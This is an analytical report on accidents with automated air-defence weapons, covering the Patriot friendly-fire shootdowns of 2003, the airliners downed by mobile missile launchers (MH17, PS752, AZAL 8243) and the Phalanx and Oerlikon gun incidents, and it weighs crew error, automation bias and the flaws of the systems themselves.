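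On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier past Karbala in central Iraq. A Patriot missile hit one of them and killed its pilot. There are two main explanations of what the Patriot crews saw.

The official account of the Navy jet's loss comes from US Central Command, which ran the war. As The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises it, one battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command post, which made the same mistake. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, also took the jet for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit the battery was defending. Each report made the other units more confident. The command post then ordered the launch of two missiles.

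According to Hawley, radar interference created a false track, making the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer controlling the battle at the command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. When the Patriot missile reached the place where the target should have been, its seeker found the F/A-18 instead. Scharre gives the same explanation, relying partly on Hawley, but adds that nobody knows for certain why the missile hit the jet.

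Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, gives an account that overlaps with both. Riggs, a television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion but left before the shootdown, and relied on unnamed sources for that night's events. They said the forward battery's screens showed the jet as a highly credible ballistic missile, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. An officer at the command post ordered the launchers up, which set off an automatic launch. The operators could have opened a panel showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone checked.

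The versions may differ less than they seem to about who fired, because with the batteries in automatic mode, an order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to launch, whatever the officer intended. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command's investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but their summary gave no details.

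Whether the track was the jet or a phantom is harder to settle. Riggs had seen both kinds of error in Kuwait in the weeks before the invasion. Missiles that did not exist repeatedly appeared on the battalion's screens. Once, a contractor burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. On 2 April, the other F/A-18 changed on the screens from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. That slightly favours the official version, because it suggests the system was mislabelling real aircraft that night. However, the battalion's data recorders were all broken, so investigators could not reconstruct the displays with any confidence.

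If the computer mislabelled the jet, a better check of its speed or identity might have exposed the error and saved the pilot. If the track was false, a working IFF transponder on the F/A-18 might not have helped, because the Patriot crew was focused on a missile that wasn't there. These accounts all leave out whether the transponder was working and exactly how many seconds the crew had.

The forward battery was much better connected than the one that shot down the Tornado, but its links spread the error. Two radars that make independent mistakes will rarely make the same one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each shows a false missile in one scan out of 100. Both would then show one in only one scan out of 10,000, so a second report would be strong confirmation. But if the same interference affects both radars, or one crew has already seen the other's label, the second report may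 add no evidence.

About 100 miles farther south, another battery had orders to fire at the second F/A-18. Its officers had more time and held fire while they examined the flight data, so the jet survived. The next day, according to Riggs's sources, the forward battery's radar showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had authority to shoot and had lost contact with the command post, which left it as isolated as the crew that had shot down the Tornado. But its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire, which probably protected several friendly aircraft.

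Riggs quotes an internal Army report that found that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

### How much was the crews' fault?

A week after the F/A-18's loss, a senator asked the head of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency whether human or mechanical error had caused the incidents. "I think it may be both," the general replied. The later inquiries mostly agreed that both contributed, but divided the responsibility differently.

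American and British investigators shared their evidence on the Tornado, and their accounts differed mainly in emphasis. Central Command stressed the failure of the British jet's transponder, which led Patriot to misidentify it, and said the crew was not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but it listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's IFF, the planning of routes and airspace, and the instructions to aircrew.

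The British emphasis is more convincing. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, and some of those aircraft were bound to have faulty transponders. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. If a failed transponder and a normal descent are enough to make a jet look like a missile, a battery will sooner or later shoot at a friendly aircraft, and the transponder fault determined which one.

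The Defense Science Board also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the Army's training of crews to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friends to each enemy and recommended giving operators more control. The Tornado's loss shows that control alone is not enough, since the operators already had the final decision and approved the computer's mistake.

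Scharre counts the crew as the third safeguard to fail that night, after the computer's classification and IFF, and attributes their decision to automation bias. That description is fair, but the decision is hard to call a personal fault. The crew had a minute to decide, one source of information and a symbol indicating that they were about to be hit. The British board also found that the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had not focused their training on recognising false alarms.

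The crews' responsibility is more open to dispute in the F/A-18 case. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it found there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley calls that hindsight and argues that the crews in both cases did what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. The speed readout offered a way to test the label, and the southern battery's officers took the time to look at such data, but those officers were not under a missile's predicted point of impact. The Defense Science Board warns that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the three incidents. That limitation applies most to the F/A-18 case.

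### What STAMP adds to a list of errors

The British board listed eight factors, but the list does not make clear how one led to another. McCarthy re-examined the Tornado case with STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a method developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organisation is supposed to set limits on the level below and get back enough information to see whether those limits are working. Each controller, human or automated, also relies on a process model, its picture of what it controls. Accidents tend to happen when that picture is wrong, and can happen even if no component has broken.

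The investigator works upwards from the aircraft and the battery, asking at each level what control was missing and why people's decisions made sense to them. The table gives the main results.

| Level | Missing control | Mistaken belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot crew | No Mode 1 codes or data link; criteria too broad | The target is a missile, and Mode 4 is enough to identify friends |
| Tornado crew | No cockpit warning of the IFF fault | The IFF is working |
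| Patriot battalion headquarters | No instruction to narrow the criteria; too little training in identification | Possibly that IFF would protect friends from an isolated battery |
| RAF air wing | No check of every IFF mode, or of replies in flight | The ground check is enough, and pilots will see any later fault |
| Land command | No full air picture for the batteries | None given |
| Air command | Landing procedures ignored the Patriot positions | None given |
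| Combined headquarters | Weak policies on IFF checks, airspace and missile criteria | Ground checks are enough to ensure that IFF works |

The battery crew, the Tornado crew, the air wing and the combined headquarters all relied on the same safeguard, assuming that IFF would work, and the battalion may have done so too. In the British list, IFF appears as one fault on the aircraft and one gap in the battery's procedures. McCarthy explains why nobody had prepared a substitute.

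The method also connects factors that look separate in the list. The missing data link would normally have given the battery its Mode 1 codes, other units' identifications of aircraft and information about which missiles Iraq had, so its absence weakened three defences at once. McCarthy describes this as a deliberate risk, because commanders let the battery operate without its equipment so that it could protect troops at Camp Doha in Kuwait. But the battalion could still have told the crew by radio to narrow the criteria, and the crew could have typed in the changes by hand. This remedy is cheaper than buying better data links, and a recommendation to buy them would leave it out.

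McCarthy worked only from the published British and American summaries, so some of the beliefs in the table are guesses, particularly the battalion's. STAMP is also almost certain to find something wrong at every level, because with hindsight every headquarters could have done more. It doesn't estimate how much each missing control mattered, so it is better at finding possible remedies than at dividing up responsibility.

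McCarthy did not analyse the F/A-18 case, but STAMP also works well on Hawley's account of it. A list of errors would contain a false track and a careless order. A STAMP analysis would also include the commanders who had put the launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost. This safeguard depended on one officer knowing which mode the batteries were in, and the commanders apparently did not make sure that the officer would know.

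## Why have mobile anti-aircraft missiles shot down airliners?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a radar and missiles but almost no contact with anyone who knew which aircraft were flying. Crews of Russian-designed mobile launchers can be just as isolated, and since 2014 three such launchers have hit airliners: a Buk in Ukraine, a Tor-M1 in Iran and, by most accounts, a Pantsir in Russia. An earlier case, in 2001, involved a much larger missile and a different kind of failure.

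### What a launcher can see on its own

Each of these vehicles carries missiles, a radar and a small crew, so that it can keep fighting if the enemy destroys its headquarters. The radar measures an object's distance, direction, height and speed. The vehicle's IFF equipment generally checks only for its own side's military code, so an airliner and an enemy bomber can both appear as objects that did not reply.

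Normally a command vehicle or headquarters gives the launcher's crew the information they lack. It has a radar that searches a wider area, receives tracks from other units and has some connection to air traffic control. It may have followed an aircraft for half an hour, starting before the aircraft came within the launcher's range. A crew without a link to the command vehicle or headquarters sees an object appear on radar and has no record of its earlier path. They may not know that an airway passes overhead or that a flight is running late.

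Crews can still judge an aircraft by how it flies, since one that flies high, straight and steadily is probably an airliner. This works less well near an airport, where airliners fly low, turn and change speed. Keeping civilian aircraft away is the surest protection because it doesn't depend on the crew avoiding mistakes. In all four cases the authorities had either left the airspace open or closed too little of it.

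### Siberia Airlines 1812, 4 October 2001

During a Ukrainian exercise on the Crimean coast, a unit fired an S-200 missile at a target drone over the Black Sea. The missile hit a Tu-154 airliner flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk and killed all 78 people on board. Isolation does not explain the mistake, because the S-200 is a long-range weapon that crews fire from prepared sites, and the unit was taking part in a large, supervised exercise.

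The S-200 missile steers towards the reflection of a beam that a ground radar keeps on the target. In the usual reconstruction, a different missile destroyed the drone first, and the S-200 flew on and homed on the airliner, roughly 250 kilometres from the coast. The beam widens with distance, which makes it easier for a second aircraft to fall within it. A beam one degree wide, for example, is about one kilometre across at 60 kilometres and more than four at 250. A radar that transmits continuously also measures speed much more easily than distance, so it can be hard to tell a near object from a far one in the same beam.

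The organisers had closed the area where the missile was supposed to go during the exercise. The airliner was outside that area, on an ordinary airway, but still within the missile's range.

The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air crashes in much of the former Soviet Union, concluded that an S-200 had destroyed the airliner. Ukraine at first denied this, then paid the victims' families without accepting legal liability. Ukrainian courts later rejected the airline's claim for damages after hearing experts dispute the missile's role. The committee's explanation is much more convincing, because the unit fired a missile with enough range at the right time.

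People ordered the launch against a legitimate target, but the missile homed in on an airliner that nobody had chosen. We can therefore learn something about automatic homing from this case, but very little about computers that identify targets. The missile needed at least two minutes to reach the airliner. It relied on the ground radar, so the crew could have stopped it by switching off the beam, but they apparently did not realise anything was wrong.

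### Malaysia Airlines 17, 17 July 2014

Flight 17 was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, 33,000 feet above eastern Ukraine, when a Buk missile exploded beside the cockpit, killing all 298 people on board. Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army on the ground.

A Buk unit normally includes a command vehicle, a separate search radar and several launchers. Each launcher has its own radar, which can find and track a target without the other vehicles but covers only a sector of the sky. An international team of police and prosecutors traced the launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 to a Russian army brigade from Kursk. It had crossed the border without the rest of its unit, fired from a field near the village of Pervomaiskyi and returned to Russia soon afterwards.

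In November 2022 a Dutch court accepted most of this. It convicted three men, in their absence, of murder for their part in obtaining and deploying the launcher, and acquitted a fourth. The court did not establish who was in the vehicle, who gave the order to fire or why. It thought the crew had probably meant to hit a military aircraft, but held that this did not excuse the defendants, who had no legal right to shoot down military aircraft either. In 2025 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization found that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft, and the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible. That court also thought a mistake was the most likely explanation. Russia denies responsibility.

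The evidence that the crew believed they were firing at a Ukrainian military aircraft is indirect but good. The separatists had wanted protection from Ukrainian aircraft and had shot down several that summer. Soon after the launch, one of the convicted men reported by phone that they had brought down a "Sushka", a nickname for a Sukhoi combat jet. A social media page linked to another convicted man announced the destruction of an An-26, a propeller-driven transport. These reports conflict, which suggests that the people around the launcher did not know what it had hit. An An-26 cannot fly nearly as high or as fast as flight 17 was, and the launcher's radar would have measured both height and speed. Either the crew never took the target for an An-26, or they did not compare those measurements with what that aircraft can do.

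No public evidence shows what the computer displayed or which mode the crew had selected. A Buk launcher can automate much of the tracking and the firing calculations, but a person ordinarily decides whether to launch. The case provides strong evidence that operating a launcher without the rest of its unit is dangerous, but almost no evidence about the risks of automation.

The Dutch Safety Board, which investigated the crash of Flight 17, concluded in 2015 that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace completely before the crash. Three days before it, after losing a transport aircraft at more than 6,000 metres (about 20,000 feet), Ukraine had closed the airspace only up to 32,000 feet. Flight 17 was flying legally at 33,000 feet, well within a Buk's range. On the day of the crash, 160 airliners crossed the area before Ukraine closed the remaining airspace. Airlines could have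 avoided the war zone without waiting for Ukraine to act, but most treated open airspace as safe.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752, 8 January 2020

Iran fired ballistic missiles at American bases in Iraq at about two in the morning, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and expected the United States to strike back. According to World of Aviation, Iran raised its air defence alert at around four and put the military in charge of approving departures. The military approved flight 752, a Boeing 737 leaving Tehran for Kyiv, at 6:10. A few minutes later, a Tor-M1 launcher belonging to the Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, fired two missiles at it. All 176 people on board died.

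Iran's investigators blamed a chain of errors that began when the launcher moved to a new position. A launcher's radar measures directions relative to the vehicle, so after each move the crew must tell the system which way is north. This crew did not do so properly, and Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, reports that the system's north was off by 107 degrees.

The airliner was heading northwest, on 309 degrees, but the 107-degree error made it appear to be heading roughly northeast, on 56 degrees (309 + 107 − 360). The error turned its position by the same angle, so an aircraft southeast of the launcher, at 140 degrees for example, would have appeared in the southwest, at 247. The airliner's distance, height and speed stayed correct.

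Flight PS752 was leaving the airport but flying towards the launcher, so the crew would have seen it getting closer even with a properly aligned radar. The misalignment changed where it seemed to have come from, so an aircraft climbing out of Tehran's main airport looked like a hostile aircraft or missile heading towards the capital, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). The missiles would still have been aimed correctly, because they were on the same vehicle as the radar and shared its error. The crew could have discovered the error only by comparing their screen with something outside the vehicle.

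The operator was supposed to get permission from a coordination centre before firing. Iran's investigators found that the operator's message never reached the centre, and that the operator fired without an answer. Had the message arrived, it might still have confused the centre, because the reported position was wrong and would not have matched any known flight, but that confusion should have been a reason to wait.

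#### What outsiders made of Iran's account

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) calls Iran's account plausible but notes that Iran gave no evidence for it. The Canadian government, which had lost many citizens and residents on the flight, also set up a forensic team under a former intelligence official. The team's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* accepts that a misalignment was likely and calculates that an error of 105 degrees would have made the airliner appear to come from the direction of Iraq.

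Canada's Forensic Team mainly objected that someone should have noticed the launcher's misalignment. The launcher had been in place for about six hours and had probably been operating for that time. Other airliners used the airport that morning, and on a misaligned screen they would all have appeared to fly courses that made no sense. The team concluded that the unit's immediate commanders very likely missed numerous opportunities to correct the error. Messages may not have got through because the network was overloaded, or the commanders may have had too much work to process them. The team also criticised Iran for examining only the operator when it looked for military failings.

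That criticism is fair. A misaligned radar is a convenient explanation for the Revolutionary Guards because it makes the disaster mostly one crew's fault. In 2023 an Iranian court gave the launcher's commander the heaviest sentence of the ten people it convicted. The explanation is also incomplete, because the airliner was at several thousand feet and climbing, while a cruise missile on its way to a target normally stays low. An aligned radar would have placed the aircraft near the airport, but even the misaligned one gave the crew some reason to doubt that it was a cruise missile.

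An Ontario court ruled in 2021 that the shootdown was probably intentional, in a case that Iran did not defend. The Canadian team, which had access to intelligence, found no evidence of premeditation, according to the Canadian radio station CJME. The team's finding deserves more weight because the team tested several explanations, while the court heard only one side. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine have since taken Iran to the International Court of Justice.

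Iran's decision to leave its airspace open is harder to excuse than the operator's decision to fire. A government may keep its airspace open before a surprise attack to avoid revealing the plan, but Iran's attack had been public for hours when flight 752 took off. Iran relied on the military to clear each departure, which protects an airliner only if every launcher crew is told of the clearance. The coordination system had identified flight 752 as an airliner and cleared it to leave, but the crew that shot it down apparently did not know this. Another Ontario court later held the airline liable too, for failing to properly assess the risk of taking off that morning.

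### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 25 December 2024

Flight 8243 was an Embraer 190 from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, where air defences were expecting Ukrainian drones. After two failed attempts to land, its captain turned back for Baku, and something exploded near the aircraft, which lost all three hydraulic systems. The pilots steered with the engines across the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people on board, 38 died.

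Two records cover the minutes before the explosion. One is a February 2025 preliminary accident report from Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport, *Предварительный отчет по результатам расследования авиационного происшествия*, which draws on the flight recorders and radio traffic. The other is a leaked statement by the launcher's commander, which appears in The Insider's *Russian officer’s report on December passenger plane strike published by Azerbaijani media*. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, judged the statement most likely authentic and obtained a recorded call in which the officer confirmed writing it. Caucasian Knot's *Azerbaijani journalists publish names of those involved in AZAL plane crash* adds details from Minval, an Azerbaijani outlet that did not name its sources. The table combines these accounts and uses Grozny time.

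| Time | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 07:26 | The pilots report that they have lost GPS | Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport |
| 08:02 | Grozny tower tells them it cannot see them on its display | Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport |
| 08:09 | The air defence division's radars lose the airliner for about four minutes | Caucasian Knot |
| 08:11 | The launcher detects a possible target | The Insider |
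| 08:12:49 | The tower tells the airliner to turn north | Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport |
| 08:13 | The launcher's commander receives an order by phone to destroy the target | The Insider |
| 08:13:31 | The cockpit recorder picks up a bang | Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport |
| 08:13:33 | The first missile leaves the launcher | The Insider |
| 08:13:56 | The recorder picks up a second bang | Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport |
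| 08:15 | The closure of Grozny's airspace takes effect | Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport |
| 08:21:42 | A controller in Rostov tells Grozny about the closure | Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport |

The first bang comes two seconds before the launch that presumably caused it, so the clocks must have disagreed by several seconds. Otherwise the records fit well. The recorders show the airliner climbing steeply at 225 knots, or 116 metres a second, and the officer's target was also climbing, at between 80 and 120 metres a second. These figures make it hard to believe the officer's claim, in voice messages that Minval obtained, to have fired in a completely different direction from the airliner.

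According to the statement, the launcher was isolated and the officer had no reliable way to communicate. Mobile phone reception was unreliable, and soldiers had laid fibre-optic cable to the position but had not connected it. The officer told the command post that fog was blocking the launcher's optical sight, but still received an order to fire.

In this case the superiors may have known as little as the crew. If Minval is right that the division's radars lost the airliner between 08:09 and 08:13, the command post had no continuous track to match to the launcher's new target, so a known airliner could have reappeared as an unknown object. Grozny tower was speaking to the pilots 42 seconds before the first bang, but whoever gave the order apparently either did not check with the tower or did not get an answer in time.

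The target's steep climb was probably better evidence than its speed that it was not a drone, since a drone near the end of an attack has little reason to climb. The target was flying far faster than the propeller-driven drones Ukraine mostly used, but Ukraine had also begun to use faster jet-powered ones. The Insider argues that the target's speed and an altitude of eight kilometres ruled out a drone, but it mistakes the target's distance for its altitude.

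Turan's *Badgering of Russian troops* gives a less well-supported account, from an anonymous Russian channel, of a second Pantsir at the airport. It reports that this launcher's commander saw the airliner and held fire, but could not warn the other launcher because neither the landline nor the mobile network worked. It also reports that commanders did not receive civilian flight schedules. Both claims are consistent with the leaked statement, but neither has stronger support.

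#### A malfunction or an order?

The equipment has a larger role in the official explanations. According to the Kremlin's *Meeting with President of Azerbaijan Ilham Aliyev* (2025), President Putin attributed the crash to a Ukrainian drone in the area and "technical malfunctions" in Russian air defence. He said that two missiles had exploded perhaps ten metres from the aircraft, possibly by self-destructing, and he thought that pieces of the missiles had done more of the damage than their warheads. In April 2026 Russia and Azerbaijan announced a settlement that included compensation. The *Joint Statement* published by Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system".

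The word "unintended" is accurate if it means that nobody intended to hit an airliner, but it is very weak evidence that the launcher fired without a command. According to the leaked statement, an officer twice ordered an operator to fire, after a superior had ordered the target's destruction. A Pantsir does have automatic functions, and neither government has published technical evidence about how this one was set. But the statement is specific, the officer had little to gain by inventing an order, and the timing and flight data support the account.

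The interim statement from Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport, *Промежуточное сообщение о ходе расследования авиационного происшествия* (2025), concludes that warhead fragments presumably damaged the aircraft, which is hard to reconcile with Putin's version. The investigators could not establish whose warhead it was. Russia closed its criminal case in December 2025 without holding anyone responsible, according to The Insider. Kazakhstan continued its inquiry after the settlement, and in spring 2026 The Astana Times reported in *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* that the final conclusions were expected within months.

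The investigators are also examining how Russia, Azerbaijan and the airline assessed the risk of flying near a conflict. The pilots had reported losing GPS 47 minutes before the first bang. Jamming is a common defence against drones, so the loss was at least a hint that the airport might be under threat. Caucasian Knot reports that a drone warning had covered the region since 03:26, yet the order to close the airspace around Grozny came only at 08:12. Even if carried out promptly, that order could have protected an airliner already there only if the people firing had waited for it to leave.

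### Would an automatic launcher have done better?

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, argues that the Tor's operators classified flight 752 by hand, and that the system could have recognised a friendly aircraft if they had used automatic mode. The article cites no evidence for the first claim, and the second is doubtful. Because the radar was misaligned by 107 degrees, a computer using its data would also have placed the airliner on the wrong course, outside any civilian corridor in its memory. To do better, the computer would have needed information that did not depend on the radar's alignment, such as the airliner's transponder code, and equipment and rules that used that information.

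In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) use air defence accidents, including flights 17 and 752, to argue that automation has turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, whose approval of an attack may mean little. The Patriot cases support this well, because the computer gave the crews a false label for the aircraft. Nobody outside the countries that controlled the launchers knows what the computer showed in the cases of flights 17 and 752, so it is hard to say that those crews trusted it too much.

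Their list of what operators need is more useful here. It includes understanding how the system works, knowing enough about the surrounding situation and being able to question the machine's results. The crew near Tehran did not know enough about the situation, and perhaps did not understand the system well enough either, if they did not know how to check the alignment. The officer at Grozny reported being unable to see the target but still received an order to fire, so better software in the launcher would have helped only if it had supplied the fact that the tower already had.

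## How have automatic guns and other short-range defences hit the wrong target?

In most of the known accidents with close-in weapons, the crews knew which ships, aircraft and soldiers were around them, unlike the crews that shot down airliners, who did not know what they were firing at. The gun still fired at the wrong object, or in a direction where friendly forces were in the way.

### How Phalanx fires by itself

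The US Navy and many of its allies protect their ships with Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20 mm gun that carries its own radars and computer on the same mounting. The Navy approved it for production in 1978 and began fitting it to non-combatant ships in 1984, according to Fandom's *Phalanx CIWS*, a wiki article. (CIWS stands for close-in weapon system.)

In supervised mode, which crews usually call automatic, the gun repeats the same cycle:

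1. The search radar picks up a moving object.
2. The computer compares the object's speed and course with preset limits. It checks whether the object is moving at a missile's speed, whether it is getting closer, and whether its path would bring it to the ship.
3. If the object passes these tests, a second radar locks on, the mounting turns, and the gun opens fire once the object is in range.
4. The radar follows the bullets as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim to bring the two together.
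5. When the object no longer meets the limits, the gun stops and the search starts again.

Watts says in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, that Phalanx can reportedly track six targets at once and engage missiles "without immediate human supervision". A sailor can still order it to hold fire. But early versions fired 3,000 rounds a minute, so if the sailor took two seconds to react, the gun would already have fired 100 rounds.

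None of these steps establishes who the object belongs to, and the gun has no IFF of its own. Omitting this check is reasonable if the crew switches on automatic mode only when anything fast and approaching is likely to be a missile. In an exercise, or among friendly ships and aircraft, the crew has to make up for the missing check by controlling when and in which direction the gun may fire.

The computer also has no information about what lies beyond the target. It follows one target at a time, and the radar filters out slow objects such as waves and ships, including any friendly ship behind the target, so that they don't swamp the search. Most bullets miss something as small as a missile and can travel about five kilometres, although the gun is effective only to about 1.5 kilometres. Built-in limits on the firing arc stop the gun from hitting its own ship's mast or deck, but they can't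 protect other ships, because those move. A battleship 270 metres long, seen side-on from four kilometres away, covers nearly four degrees of the horizon, and a gun following a low target across those four degrees is also aiming at the battleship.

### El Paso and Iwo Jima, 1989

In October 1989 the amphibious cargo ship El Paso and the assault ship Iwo Jima were exercising in the Atlantic, southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Phalanx rounds from El Paso struck Iwo Jima's bridge, killing an officer and injuring a sailor. NAVSEA's *Naval Vessel Historical Evaluation* (2019), a US Navy review of whether El Paso deserved historic status, confirms the hit and the casualties but gives no cause.

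In the usual account, the gun had already hit its target, a drone. It then fired at the wreckage as it fell towards the sea, with Iwo Jima in the line of fire. If that is right, the gun was probably working as designed, because missile wreckage can still do a lot of damage. Carl Schuster, a retired US Navy captain quoted in ABC17 News' *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, estimates that when Phalanx destroys a subsonic cruise missile, about 2% of the debris might still reach the ship, or up to 70% if the missile is faster. A rule that stopped the gun at the first hit would have been safer for Iwo Jima but more dangerous for a ship under real attack.

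The crew presumably knew which object was the drone and which was the other ship. They needed a limit on the gun's arc that accounted for Iwo Jima's position at that moment and where the drone might fall.

### Jarrett and Missouri, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx gun on the US frigate Jarrett hit the battleship Missouri. Missouri was shelling Iraqi troops in Kuwait that day when Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at it. The battleship launched flares and chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that draws missiles away. The missile crossed close behind Missouri, and the British destroyer Gloucester shot it down, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's official note, *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, which does not mention Jarrett.

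In both secondary accounts, Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode and fired at Missouri's chaff, but the accounts differ on when. The encyclopedia article *USS Jarrett* places the firing during the Silkworm attack, at about five in the morning. It reports that four rounds hit Missouri, two to three miles away, and injured nobody. That distance is well beyond the gun's effective range, but its bullets can travel that far.

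The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes two alarms. In the first, Missouri's crew switched the ship's four Phalanx guns to automatic, but they did not fire. The Silkworm missile was out of range of Jarrett's gun. That afternoon, the crew of the British destroyer Exeter saw smoke on shore, where Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well, and warned the other ships of a probable missile. Missouri launched chaff again. The chaff came down between Missouri and Jarrett, and Jarrett's gun locked on to it and fired.

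The second version is more detailed, and the first may have merged two alarms into one. If the second is right, there was no missile when Jarrett's gun fired. The gun's computer is designed to pick out fast, approaching objects, and a chaff cloud only drifts with the wind, so the gun may have reacted to the much faster cartridges that carry the chaff into the air.

Either way, two defences that worked separately were dangerous when used together. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, in which a change in one part directly affects another. The crews had good reason to launch chaff from Missouri and to leave Jarrett's gun in automatic mode. Somebody had to consider both ships at once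 to see the danger, during what looked like a missile attack.

### Yūgiri and the A-6, 1996

On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was practising with its Phalanx guns about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, during a multinational exercise. An American A-6 attack jet flew past at 700 feet and 340 knots, towing a target about six feet long. A Phalanx hit the jet instead of the target, setting its engines on fire and knocking out its hydraulics. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from Yūgiri picked them up within minutes.

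The crew was supposed to identify the jet before finding the target it was towing and firing. The difficulty of this depends on the length of the tow cable, and The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives two very different figures. US officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese defence official said the cable was 100 metres long.

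At 340 knots the jet covered about 175 metres a second. On a 2.5-mile (four-kilometre) cable, the target passed any given point 23 seconds after the jet. If the jet flew directly over the ship, the target came within 1.5 kilometres about 14 seconds later, when the jet was 2.5 kilometres away on the other side. On a 100-metre cable the gap was just over half a second, so the gun had almost no time to fire safely at the target. The American figure of 2.5 miles is more plausible, since few aircrews would agree to tow a target for live gunfire 100 metres behind them.

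According to The War Zone, investigators found human error after officials had first suspected a mechanical failure in the gun. In the usual account, the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the jet had left the area the gun could engage. The gun then locked on to an approaching aircraft flying at a speed and height similar to those of a slow cruise missile.

"Human error" is an accurate explanation, but it omits how much the exercise depended on timing. Everyone involved knew that the A-6 was friendly, but they had no way to enter that information into the gun and could only keep it from firing. Later versions of Phalanx have infrared and video cameras aligned with the barrels, so an operator can see what the gun is pointing at. A camera would probably have shown the crew a jet instead of a small target, if someone had checked the image before giving the order to fire.

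### Lohatlha, 2007

The deadliest accident with a gun of this kind happened on land, at the South African army's training ground at Lohatlha. On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon GDF-005 anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers there and injured 14 others. The GDF-005 has two 35 mm barrels on a mounting that electric motors can turn. Either a separate radar and computer or the gun's own crew can aim it.

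Several of these guns stood in a line for a live-fire exercise, reportedly shooting at a target on the ground. One jammed, swung round towards its neighbours and fired along the line. Early press reports described a computerised gun firing uncontrollably until it had emptied its magazines, but later ones described a much shorter burst. A short burst would have been enough to cause the harm, because the two barrels together fire about 18 explosive shells a second.

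Reporters quickly asked whether software was to blame, and the accident became known abroad as a case of a robot cannon killing its own side. From the start, there was little evidence of a software fault. An army spokesman assumed the problem was mechanical, but also mentioned that the gun was computerised. The defence analyst Helmoed-Römer Heitman said that if a computer error was the cause, the reason might never come to light, but he had not established that such an error occurred.

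The military's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Defence Minister Mosiuoa Lekota announced the main findings in early 2008 and reportedly attributed the gun's sudden swing to a small pin that had sheared inside its turning mechanism. The public apparently did not receive the full technical evidence, so outsiders cannot check how thoroughly the board tested the software.

The mechanical explanation is still much more convincing. A computer that selects aircraft is unlikely to select a row of guns on the ground, and if the crew was aiming at a ground target, the radar and computer probably had no part in the shooting. But a sheared pin alone does not explain why the gun was firing as it turned. One guess is that the jam cleared while the firing circuit was still live.

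The lesson of Lohatlha depends heavily on which explanation is right. If a pin broke, the same thing could have happened to any motor-driven gun, and the incident is hardly evidence about machines that choose targets. Whatever the cause, solid stops on the mounting that kept the barrels from pointing at the neighbouring guns might have saved the soldiers.

Perfect identification would have made little difference in most of these accidents. El Paso's gun was not aimed at Iwo Jima, and the crew at Lohatlha was not aiming at other soldiers. Jarrett's gun was aimed at a cloud of chaff, which can't respond to an IFF query. Only the A-6 could have responded, but Yūgiri's crew already knew what it was.

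### The border agency's drone, 2026

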